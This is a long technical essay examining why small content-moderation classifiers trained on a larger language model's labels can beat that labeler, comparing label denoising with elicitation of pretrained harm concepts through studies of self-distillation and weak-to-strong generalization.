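| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% |

At a 20% flip rate, a majority vote over five similar items removes most of the error. At 40%, even a vote over 15 items removes only about half. At 60%, voting increases the error because the wrong label is more common than the right one.

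Training a neural network has an effect similar to taking a majority vote among the labels of similar items. Each label shifts the network's weights towards predicting that label, and similar items shift mostly the same weights. Where their labels conflict, the shifts partly cancel, and the network learns the majority label.

Averaging fails if the network memorizes individual labels. *MANTRA* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added wrong labels to the training data of language models for code. At noise levels of 10% and 15%, F1 rose and fell during training as the models alternated between fitting the clean majority and memorizing the wrong labels. Smaller models lost accuracy quickly even at 5 to 10% noise, which is a concern for moderation students because most of them are small. A developer who stops training when F1 is low could end up with a student that has averaged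 out very little of the noise.

### Two experiments with images

The best-known examples of students outscoring the model they learned from, called the teacher, come from image recognition. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a teacher on the true labels of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then trained a student of the same design, from a new random start, to match the teacher's soft labels. A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 80% car and 10% truck, while a hard label names only the top class.

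They also ran two ablations, which are versions of an experiment with one ingredient removed. The first trained the student on the true labels and used the teacher only to weight each image by its top probability. The second kept the teacher's top probability but shuffled the others among the wrong classes. The test errors, in percent, for four sizes of the DenseNet design were:

| Network | Teacher | Student | Weights only | Shuffled wrong classes |
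|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

Every student beat its teacher by about a point. Shuffling removed between 39% and 74% of the gain, so part of the benefit came from the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other. The weights alone helped the two smaller networks but either had no effect on the larger two or hurt them. Furlanello and colleagues credit some of the gain to the class information and some to the weights, and neither works by averaging out wrong labels.

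The teachers' labels contained few errors to average out. The teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the top class in each soft label was the true one. The researchers suspect that this accuracy mattered. Their language models fitted the training text much less closely, and there the student improved only when it also trained on the true next words.

The second experiment is closer to moderation because the student learned from new items. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a teacher on ImageNet's labeled photographs and had it label about 300 million others. They dropped labels with a confidence of 0.3 or less, balanced the classes, and trained a student of equal or larger size on both the true labels and the teacher's. The "noise" in the title refers to distorting the student's input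 images and randomly switching off parts of its network during training, not to wrong labels.

After three rounds, with each student becoming the next teacher, accuracy reached 88.4%, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier model of the same family. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of the gain to a larger network and 2.9 to the method. To test the effect of noise, they used a teacher with 84.0% accuracy and a student of the same size. The student reached 85.1% with all the noise, 84.6% without the image distortions and 84.3% with no noise on the machine-labeled images. In a smaller test with 1.3 million of those images, the student without noise scored 83.2%, slightly below its teacher's 83.3%.

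They concluded that the added noise was the main cause. The teacher labels a clean photograph, and the student must give the same answer for a distorted copy, so it learns to ignore details that shouldn't matter. This may well help a student average the labels of similar items, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. More images helped only up to a point. Another student's accuracy rose from 83.4% with 1/128 of the images to 83.9% with 1/16, and using all of them added only another 0.1 percentage points.

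The true labels in the mix were essential. Xie and colleagues' smallest model reached 72.6% when trained on machine-written labels alone and 77.3% when trained on true labels. Three larger models showed similar gaps. The researchers attribute the gaps to the difference between the two collections of photographs, which is plausible. Still, a moderation student may train only on its labeler's verdicts, and the students trained that way in this experiment did worse than the same models trained on true labels.

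### Theories with label noise

Two groups of researchers have worked out when self-distillation corrects wrong labels. In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) study a problem with two equally common classes, where a fraction *p* of the training labels, chosen at random, is wrong. The teacher is a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on top of fixed features. The student is the same kind of model, trained on the same items with the teacher's probabilities as labels.

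Their theorem gives a range of *p* where the student gets every item right and the teacher gets only a fraction 1 − *p* right. For one setting of the model, the proven range is 42.3% to 47.5%. Below the true range, the teacher already gets every item right, and above it, the student fails too.

The student can beat the teacher because the teacher partly corrects the wrong labels it was trained on. Take a harmful item labeled "harmless". That label pulls the teacher's estimate towards 0, while the other harmful items, most of them correctly labeled, pull it towards 1. The teacher might settle on a 40% chance of harm, which is still wrong. But the student trains on 0.4 as the item's label instead of 0, so the same pull from the other items lifts its estimate above one half.

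The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Items from different classes have nothing in common, any two items from the same class are equally similar, the training set is infinitely large, and the strength of regularization (a penalty that keeps the model's weights small) falls within a certain range. The proof also measures accuracy on the training items, where the teacher has fitted some of the wrong labels. The teacher hasn't been fitted to a wrong label for a new item, so if that item is as similar to its class as the others are, the teacher's equations classify it correctly too.

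The theorem's setup also differs from moderation. Its teacher is the first model to learn from noisy labels, and its student is the second. In moderation, the labeler produces the noisy labels, so the student corresponds to the theorem's teacher. The result applies more directly when a developer trains a second classifier on the first one's outputs, somewhat as the Qwen team did when it relabeled its data.

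The experiments by Das and Sanghavi avoid the problem with training items because they measure accuracy on new images. On Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, the student scored 0.04 points below its teacher with no wrong labels, but 2.5 points above it with 10% wrong, 6.1 with 30% and 8.5 with 50%. One would expect this pattern if the student beats its teacher by removing noise.

*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) extends the theory to many classes and repeated rounds. Jeong and Chung find that a model's output for a training item mixes the item's own label, the average label of all items in its true class, and a uniform guess. Each round reduces the weight on the item's own label faster than the weight on the class average, so self-distillation in effect averages labels over similar items. After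 too many rounds, only the uniform guess is left and the model can no longer tell the classes apart.

With two classes and a flip rate of η, their condition for perfect accuracy after *t* rounds becomes:

1 − 2η > 1 / (*s*ᵗ − 1)

Here *s* is a number above 1 that depends on how similar the items within a class are. If *s* is 2, the first model, which trains directly on the noisy labels, never gets every item right. The second gets every item right at flip rates below 33%, and the third at rates below 43%.

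This result also assumes balanced classes and an equal degree of similarity within each class, and it replaces part of the model with a linear approximation. The similarity assumption is the hardest to accept for moderation, because a joke about killing a friend may look more like a real threat than like other harmless messages. Averaging over similar messages would then mix up the two classes.

### A rival account without label noise

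Self-distillation also helps when the labels are clean, and averaging out wrong labels can't explain that. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, offer the main alternative explanation. They start by observing that most objects have several features that could identify them. A car has headlights, wheels and windows, and a photograph usually shows all of them.

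A network that has learned to spot wheels classifies most cars correctly, so training does little to make it learn headlights too. It memorizes the few training photographs without visible wheels and then fails on new ones. Which feature a network learns depends on its random starting weights. A teacher that relies on headlights may give a cat with headlight-like eyes a 10% chance of being a car. The student has to learn about headlights to match that number, and if its own starting weights also led it to learn wheels, it ends up with the features of two networks.

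In Allen-Zhu and Li's theoretical model, self-distillation cuts the error roughly in half, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes nearly all of it. In practice, a ResNet-34 network scored 71.7% on CIFAR-100, its self-distilled student 73.1%, and the averaged outputs of ten networks 76.9%. They argue that label noise does not explain these gains, since the networks fitted their training labels perfectly and the data had almost no wrong labels. On artificial data without multiple features per class, averaging several networks brought no clear benefit, even when 10% of the labels were wrong.

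This seems to conflict with the results of Das and Sanghavi, whose students gained nothing when the labels were clean. They also used ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and with clean labels their student did 0.2 points worse than its teacher. But they trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network, so the student could not learn new features. It could improve only by removing noise, and it gained only when the labels were noisy. Feature learning and noise removal are probably both real mechanisms, and a student whose whole network is trained on noisy labels could benefit from both.

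Most moderation students can gain little from the many-features effect. A soft label over 100 classes contains 99 independent numbers, and many of them reflect which features the teacher uses. A soft label over two classes contains only one, the probability of harm, and a hard label reduces that to yes or no. Consistent with this, the born-again students beat their teachers in just five of eight comparisons on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and by at most 0.31 points. Allen-Zhu and Li note that their theory can be adapted to two classes if each class has more features, so some of the effect could remain.

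Hard labels also remove the student's advantage in Das and Sanghavi's theorem. In the range where the student outperforms the teacher, the teacher's verdicts are wrong on exactly the mislabeled items. A student trained on only those verdicts would receive the original noisy labels and become a copy of the teacher.

*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) uses this kind of theory to show that a small student tolerates more noise if a language model gives its two best labels for each item instead of one. When the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", the two best labels are always the same pair, so they contain no information. The method could help only with finer categories, such as ExpGuard's 13 kinds of harm.

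A moderation student trained on hard yes-or-no verdicts therefore has to rely mostly on the basic mechanism, a vote among similar items.

### A labeler at temperature zero

One objection is that developers often run labelers at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. Apart from small technical variations, such a labeler gives the same verdict every time it reads the same text, so there seem to be no random errors to average out.

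The student averages single verdicts on many similar items, rather than repeated verdicts on one item. A labeler that always gives the same text the same verdict can still be inconsistent across similar texts. It may always pass "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" and always flag "I will kill you if you spoil the finale". If the student can't find a rule that separates the two, it can't distinguish the second verdict from a coin flip. Similarly, a computer's random number generator is fully deterministic, but its output has no pattern that a user could exploit.

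Irrelevant details other than wording can also affect a verdict. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) finds that when language models score search results, their decisions depend on the order in which the results appear. An error caused by the order would recur on every run if the order stayed fixed, but reshuffling the results could remove it. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 5 to 40 different orders.

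Averaging doesn't remove the labeler's mistakes when the student can learn the pattern behind them. If the labeler passes every harmful request that is phrased as fiction, the student will easily learn that rule, because it fits thousands of labels. A more capable student can learn more such patterns. A student from the same model family as its labeler may be especially good at this, since it has probably learned similar associations.

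Averaging also fails for rare kinds of harm. If a training set has only two posts about some obscure poison, there are too few similar examples to correct a wrong label. And if the student treats those posts as similar to harmless chemistry questions, the labels on those questions will override a correct one.

So label denoising is still possible when the labeler runs at temperature zero, even though re-running it on identical text reveals almost none of its scattered mistakes.

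### What label denoising predicts

If denoising explains a student's lead over its labeler, the lead should grow with the number of labels and then level off. The student needs enough similar examples of each kind of item to average out the labeler's random errors, and beyond that point extra labels change little. The noisier the labels, the more of them the student needs before its lead levels off.

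The student's lead should also depend on what share of the labeler's errors are random. Suppose a labeler is wrong on 20% of items. Half of these mistakes cover entire groups of similar items, and the other half are spread at random over the remaining groups. If the student takes the majority label among five similar items, its error falls to about 11%. With 15 items it falls to about 10%, and more labels won't lower it further. If all the mistakes covered entire groups, the student's error would stay at 20%.

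If averaging out random errors is enough, a classifier that starts from random weights should also beat the labeler, provided it has enough labels and can tell which items are alike. Telling which texts are alike is hard without pretraining, because two threats may not share a single word. A failure without pretraining would therefore be weaker evidence against this explanation than a success would be for it.

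If a student only averages out its labeler's random errors, it should do worse than the labeler on items the labeler usually gets wrong. For example, if the labeler misses 60% of posts that reveal a home address, a student that treats those posts as one group and takes the majority label from 15 of them should miss 79%. A student that catches more of these posts than its labeler, at the same false-positive rate on benign posts, must be using something other than the majority label.

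## How imperfect labels can elicit a harm concept learned in pretraining

If a student trained only on its labeler's decisions catches home addresses that the labeler usually misses, its pretraining must have helped. On the elicitation account, the base model already makes many distinctions, and the labels only have to indicate which one the developer wants.

### A direction that tracks harm

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a layer might produce 4,096 of them, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If harmful prompts tend to land in one region of that space and harmless ones in another, the direction from the center of the harmless region to the center of the harmful one tracks harm.

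A linear probe is trained to find such a direction. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total is high enough. The model stays frozen, so the probe can only use information that the activations already contain.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These included base models, which have only been through pretraining, and chat models, which have also had safety training. In both kinds of model, classifiers trained on activations from beyond the first few layers distinguished malicious questions from ordinary ones with over 95% accuracy. The researchers conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining.

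The classifiers could have reached this accuracy by detecting differences in topic or style, because the malicious questions came from three published collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that their classifiers did no better than chance on the model's input layer. But these classifiers used only the last position in each text, which at the input layer contains just the final word fragment or punctuation mark, so the classifiers in later layers could still have relied on vocabulary.

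Tsatsos (2026) ran a harder test in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the 450 prompts of XSTest. These include harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, and harmful ones with the same alarming words. He measured AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On kinds of prompt left out of training, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best classifier that saw only the text.

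Base models therefore seem to represent something about harm beyond the words themselves. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, however, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm.

### Choosing among rival concepts

A base model's activations also track many things that overlap with harm, such as violent vocabulary, an angry tone, or the kind of request that chatbots refuse. The labels have to distinguish harm from these other features, which they can do even if many of the labels are wrong.

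Suppose "harmful" matches the labels on 85% of items and "contains violent words" matches them on 75%. If the two concepts disagree on 20% of items, that 20% must consist of 15% where the label matches "harmful" and 5% where it matches "contains violent words". In a sample of 100 labeled items, those shares are about 15 items and 5 items, and "harmful" matches more of the labels about 98 times in 100. A hundred labels with a 15% error rate would usually be enough for the student to choose between two concepts it already has, though not to learn either one.

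However, the student could also match the labels perfectly by learning to predict what the labeler would say. Burns and colleagues note that a student trained in the ordinary way on unlimited data should imitate its labeler exactly. Elicitation can therefore work only if the student learns to use the harm concept before it learns to copy the labeler's mistakes. This is plausible if the student's activations already represent that concept but not the labeler's blind spots, because a small change to the weights is then enough to classify most examples correctly.

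Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, give an example outside moderation. They had a small model, Falcon-7B, answer questions like a pirate. Asked who starred in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon wrongly named John Wayne. When they put some of Falcon's answers into GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and asked the same question, GPT-3.5 also answered like a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman. It had picked up the style from the examples without the factual errors.

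Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on Falcon's answers worked less well. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the fine-tuned model wrote in pirate voice that it would find some but gave none, although the original GPT-3.5 answered easily. In Somerstep and colleagues' theory of this effect, a student fine-tuned on consistently biased labels keeps part of the bias. If training pulls the student equally towards the labels and the pretrained model, at least a quarter of each one's squared bias remains. They propose having the student relabel the data before fine-tuning, with some of the original labels in its prompt. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines three approaches in a similar framework, including plain training on the weak labels, and finds that all fall short.

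Moderation students usually get plain fine-tuning, so this is a difficulty for the elicitation explanation. It is less serious for yes-or-no verdicts than for the numerical outputs in the theory. If training on the labels lowers the student's estimate of the chance that a veiled threat is harmful from 90% to 60%, the student has absorbed much of the labeler's bias but still flags the threat.

### The original experiments

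Burns and colleagues at OpenAI designed their weak-to-strong experiments to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using small models in place of the people. In each experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The models were all base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

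The experiments covered three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles, and the third was reward modeling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

Students beat their labelers in nearly every setting, but the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak labelers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest labelers but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. In reward modeling, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. The reward modeling result is a poor sign for moderation, because it is the only one of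 the three settings that involves judging chatbot replies by human standards.

One result on reward modeling does fit elicitation well. First training the students to predict the text of the conversations raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This extra training didn't show the students which replies people had preferred, so it probably helped by making the relevant concepts more prominent in their activations.

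**Training the student to trust itself.** The largest improvement on the language tasks came from what Burns and colleagues call a confidence loss. It replaces each label with a mixture of the labeler's verdict and the student's own:

training target = (1 − α) × labeler's probability + α × student's own verdict (0 or 1)

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If the labeler gives a veiled threat a 10% chance of being harmful but the student already classifies it as harmful, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.78, so the student trains towards "harmful" even though the labeler passed the item.

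With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. The method also sets the student's threshold so that half of each batch counts as positive, which assumes that the developer knows how common each class is. That threshold suited the balanced datasets but would be wrong for most moderation traffic, so the 80% figure doesn't reliably predict how much an ordinary moderation student can recover.

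Without the confidence loss, students copied some of their labelers' errors. They agreed with the labeler more often than the labeler agreed with the gold labels, which can happen only if the two share mistakes. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to do so. When the student was much larger than its labeler, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires gold labels. This rise and fall is what one would expect if students find the intended concept first and learn the labeler's mistakes later.

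**Making a concept easier to read.** Burns and colleagues also checked whether the right answers were already present as a direction in the activations. On a subset of the language tasks, they compared three ways of using a large base model:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, trained on gold labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on the labeler's labels, then a linear probe trained on gold labels | 78% |
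| Fine-tuning on gold labels | 82% |

The ten-point difference between the first and last rows means a single direction in the base model's final layer didn't capture everything the model could learn to do. Fine-tuning on imperfect labels closed six of those ten points, so it made the correct answers easier to read. A mediocre probe result before fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out elicitation.

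**A student that had never seen a label.** A language model may have read the answers to a public dataset, or discussions of them, in pretraining. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images. The labeler was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were linear probes on two models that had learned from photographs without any labels, using a method called DINO. The students trained on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs:

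| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

A student can thus surpass its labeler using features it learned without seeing the categories. But with 40,000 labels, the student may also have benefited from averaging out AlexNet's scattered mistakes.

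### What the theory guarantees

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend a proof about when a student must improve on its labeler. The student's pretrained features stay fixed and it learns only how to combine them, which limits the patterns of scores it can produce. Suppose the correct scores are one of these patterns but the labeler's scores are not. Training takes the student to the possible pattern closest to the labeler's, and then:

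student's error ≤ labeler's error − remaining disagreement between student and labeler

All three quantities measure how far apart two sets of scores are. The result holds even if the labeler's errors are consistent, as long as the student's features can't reproduce them. If the features can reproduce them, the disagreement shrinks to zero and so does the guaranteed gain. The proof also assumes that pretraining has supplied every feature the task requires, which is a strong assumption for a small moderation model.

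In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Awano and Suzuki study a student whose features change during training. They describe each item *x* as a list of *d* numbers, and its correct score as a sum of contributions from *K* tasks:

correct score = *r*₁(θ₁ · *x*) + *r*₂(θ₂ · *x*) + … + *r*ₖ(θₖ · *x*)

Each task's contribution depends only on how far the item lies along one direction, θ. The labeler specializes in one of these tasks, such as recognizing threats. Pretraining gives the student a subspace of *s* dimensions that contains the direction for that task, but doesn't identify the direction itself. In moderation terms, pretraining has narrowed the possibilities to a family of related distinctions, and the labels are needed to identify the right one.

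Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can find the direction with a number of labels that grows roughly as *s*^(3/2) and, apart from logarithmic factors, does not depend on *d*. In their simulation, *d* is 1,024 and *s* is 128, so *s*^(3/2) is about 1,400. Ordinary training on correct labels, with items drawn from the whole space, would need roughly *d*² × *s* labels, or over 100 million. The simulated student's neurons came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps, at one label per step, while ordinary training had not finished after 20 million steps.

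Only part of this difference would carry over to moderation, because moderation students don't select the prompts they train on. Both simulated students started with the same pretrained knowledge, but the faster one selected nearly all its training items from the relevant subspace and applied a special transformation to the labeler's scores.

The theorem also doesn't show that the student beats the labeler at the labeler's own task. It guarantees only that the student's error falls to a floor set by the largest of three quantities: the error in the labeler's scores, the error in the labeler's direction, and the share of training items from other tasks. Awano and Suzuki interpret this floor as a limit on what the student can achieve, although the theorem doesn't rule out a lower error. When they write that the student surpasses the labeler, they mean that it learns the target direction while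 keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the labeler never had.

The theorem also requires a labeler that is nearly right, with errors no larger than about 1/√*s*, or 0.09 in the simulation. It would not cover a labeler that misses most posts revealing home addresses. Awano and Suzuki prove that pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels a student needs, but they don't explain how a moderation student can outscore its labeler on the labeler's own task.

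### Gains from different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how the gain depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap before training, beyond the overlap expected by chance. They paired four labelers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and used the confidence loss to train each pair on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues.

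The more the mistakes overlapped, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this was because less similar pairs also differed more in accuracy. After controlling for that difference, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still significant.

The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training, below the labelers' 79.2%. After training on the labelers' verdicts, the students reached 82.5%, which was higher than the labelers' accuracy but lower than the 86.3% reached by students trained on gold labels.

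To find out where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues looked at two groups of test items:

- On items that the labeler got wrong but a student trained on gold labels got right, the student trained on the labeler's verdicts was right 71.9% of the time. They attribute this to elicitation.
- On items that the labeler got right but the gold-trained student got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning things the labeler knew and the student did not.

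Neither figure isolates its cause. If some of the labeler's mistakes were random, a student that averaged them out would also be right on many items in the first group. Because the tasks have only two possible answers, a student that guessed would be right about half the time in either group. The finding that differences between models predict gains is better supported, because the researchers measured the differences before training.

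### Experiments with harm labels

Weak-to-strong experiments on safety tasks have mostly used small, old models. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to label prompts as safe or unsafe, then trained the next larger version on those labels. The labeler scored 0.725, the student 0.750, and a student trained on gold labels 0.863, so the first student closed 18% of the gap between the labeler and the gold-trained student. A vote among several labelers raised the labeler's score to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, which preserved most of the student's lead. On 1,000 test prompts, the original lead of 0.025 would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two models labeled no more than 162 prompts differently.

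In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues trained models to continue a text without becoming toxic. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the labeler, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. They report a performance gap recovered of 0.373, but their formula gives 0.037 / 0.059, or 0.63. Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about moderation, because the students wrote text rather than judging it.

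Yao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models, on choosing the less harmful of two chatbot replies. The smallest model in each family served as the labeler and was already accurate, choosing correctly on 90.95% of pairs for GPT-2 and 92.45% for Pythia. With longer training, the students became more like their labelers and lost accuracy. The largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than the smallest GPT-2 model, which had labeled its data. A developer who trains a student until it closely fits its labels may therefore lose the accuracy gained through elicitation.

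*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses larger models and includes training on human preferences between replies. Students often do worse than their labelers when the labeler labels data unlike its own training data. In one example about a lethal poison, GPT-4o judged only two students' replies safer than the reply people had preferred. One student had trained on gold labels and the other with the paper's own method for combining several labelers.

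Other recent work has greatly improved on the results from 2023, but on different tasks. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports students that perform nearly as well as those trained on correct labels in general knowledge, mathematics and chess. The method uses a small set of correct labels to learn which of the labeler's labels are reliable, and discards the others. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student identifies which questions require the labeler's answers. These methods help a student use what it learned in pretraining, but they also change the labels. If a moderation student beat its labeler after such filtering, that would not show that raw labels are enough.

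### What could a smaller student know?

In nearly all of these experiments the student was larger than its labeler, but in moderation it is usually much smaller. The Qwen team's largest labeling model, for example, is nearly 400 times the size of its smallest student. Both models were pretrained on enormous amounts of text, and the larger one almost certainly learned more from it, so it is hard to see what the smaller one could have learned about harm that the larger one did not.

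The available evidence on model size strengthens this objection. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, smaller students copied more of their labelers' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that, among ordinary students trained on GPT-2's labels, larger models recovered more of the gap. Qwen2.5 students recovered 30% with 7 billion parameters and 11% with 0.5 billion, and Llama 3 students recovered 17% with 8 billion and 3% with 1 billion.

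A labeler's verdicts depend on its prompt, so they may not reflect everything it learned in pretraining. In the study by Wan and colleagues, changing only the prompt could nearly double GPT-4o's mistakes. If a labeling prompt describes private information only in terms of passwords and bank details, the labeler may not flag home addresses, even though it learned in pretraining that publishing them is dangerous. A student trained on those labels might still flag addresses, because its base model represents them much like other private details. The student's concept of private information would then be better than the one in the labeler's prompt, but not better than the labeler's own. In that case, a better prompt should remove the student's advantage over the labeler.

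The student may know different things from its labeler rather than more. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the students started out less accurate than their labelers and still overtook them, but the students had at least twice as many parameters. The AlexNet experiment is closer to the moderation case because the student, a DINO ResNet-50, has better features than its labeler, AlexNet, with fewer than half as many parameters. But AlexNet had an outdated design and much weaker training, unlike a modern labeling model. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A student from the same family as its labeler is probably the least likely to know something different.

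Fine-tuning may elicit more of what a model knows than prompting does. Labelers are usually prompted, while students are fine-tuned. Burns and colleagues found that on seven language tasks, most models did poorly when prompted, even with five worked examples, and much better after fine-tuning on gold labels. For the largest models, prompting with examples came close to fine-tuning on many tasks, so a large labeler might perform almost as well prompted as it would fine-tuned. The gap could be wider on a platform's own policy than on these public datasets, which the models may have encountered in pretraining.

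The prompt is the most plausible of these answers for a typical moderation student, because it requires only that the student have an ordinary understanding of harm and that the labeler was given poor instructions. The different-knowledge explanation has better experimental support, but nearly all of it comes from students larger than their labelers. For a student as small as the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT, elicitation should not be the default explanation.

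### What elicitation predicts

If a student beats its labeler because of elicitation, a few hundred labels may be enough to produce much of its lead. Tsatsos trained his probes on only 450 prompts, although these were correctly labeled. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high accuracy for probes on 55 kinds of harm, each trained on ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. This evidence is limited because the models had already been instruction-tuned and each probe was tested on only about two prompts. Noisy labels would also increase the number of examples needed. Still, elicitation should help with kinds of harm that are rare in the training data, where label denoising has too few similar examples to average.

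The base model should also separate harmful from harmless items before it is trained on the labeler's labels. This has to be tested on items the labeler gets wrong, because the labeler is right on most of the test set and high overall accuracy could come mainly from those items. If a probe trained on gold labels does well on held-out items that the labeler gets wrong, the student had useful knowledge to draw on. A poor result would be inconclusive, since the knowledge may be there in a form that only fine-tuning brings out.

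Elicitation should correct some of the labeler's consistent errors, whereas taking the majority label would make them worse. For example, if a labeler tends to miss posts that reveal a home address, an elicited student should catch more of them without flagging more harmless posts. It may still miss some, because students also learn their labelers' mistakes. Its advantage over the labeler on these posts should be largest early in training and shrink as it fits the labels more closely.

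Finally, a student that starts from random weights has no pretrained knowledge to elicit, so it should gain nothing through this mechanism. It could still gain in other ways. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a randomly initialized student can outperform its labeler when the student is a more flexible kind of network. A better test of elicitation is whether the student's lead over its labeler grows with the quality of its pretraining when its design, size and labels are fixed.

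## Why theory alone cannot separate the two explanations

Researchers have proved many theorems about when a student beats its labeler. Some proofs rely on pretraining and others don't, but in most of them the student does better because it fails to reproduce part of the labeler's error. Both averaging and pretrained knowledge can cause that failure, so a developer can't use the theorems to determine which one produced a particular student's lead.

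### The error a student can't reproduce

Suppose a moderation model gives each item a harm score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Let *f* be the correct scores, *g* the labeler's scores and *e* = *g* − *f* the labeler's error. The symbol ‖*e*‖² means the average squared error over all items.

As in the proof by Yao, Yang and colleagues, the student's features are fixed, and training on unlimited labels gives the closest match to the labeler's scores that those features can produce. This step, called a projection, splits any set of scores into a part the student can reproduce, written with a *P*, and a remainder it can't, written with a *Q*. The correct scores are *f* = *Pf* + *Qf* and the labeler's error is *e* = *Pe* + *Qe*, so a student trained on the labeler's scores, *f* + *e*, learns *Pf* + *Pe*.

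The two parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive the result:

labeler's error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²

student's error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qf*‖²

gain = ‖*Qe*‖² − ‖*Qf*‖²

The student keeps the *Pe* part of the labeler's error and drops the *Qe* part. It also adds an error of its own, ‖*Qf*‖², which it would make even with gold labels. We can call this its floor. If the labeler's error is 0.10, the student drops 0.07 of it, and the floor is 0.02, then the student's error is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

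A labeler's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the labelers have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can reproduce the larger part of the labelers' error.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved the original version of the guarantee that Yao, Yang and colleagues extended. The guarantee is that the gain is at least as large as the misfit, which is the average squared disagreement between the student and its labels. It assumes that the student's floor is zero. Under that assumption, the gain and the misfit are exactly equal in the projection formula, because *Qe* is the only part of the labels that the student fails to fit.

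Anyone can measure the misfit without gold labels. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. But when the floor isn't zero, their guarantee includes a correction that grows with the floor's square root. A floor of 0.01 can add a correction on the order of 0.1, which may be larger than the gain.

They suggest that the labelers with the largest misfits best elicit what a strong student already knows. The theorem doesn't require this interpretation, since scattered labeling mistakes also produce a large misfit when a student that treats similar items alike can't reproduce them.

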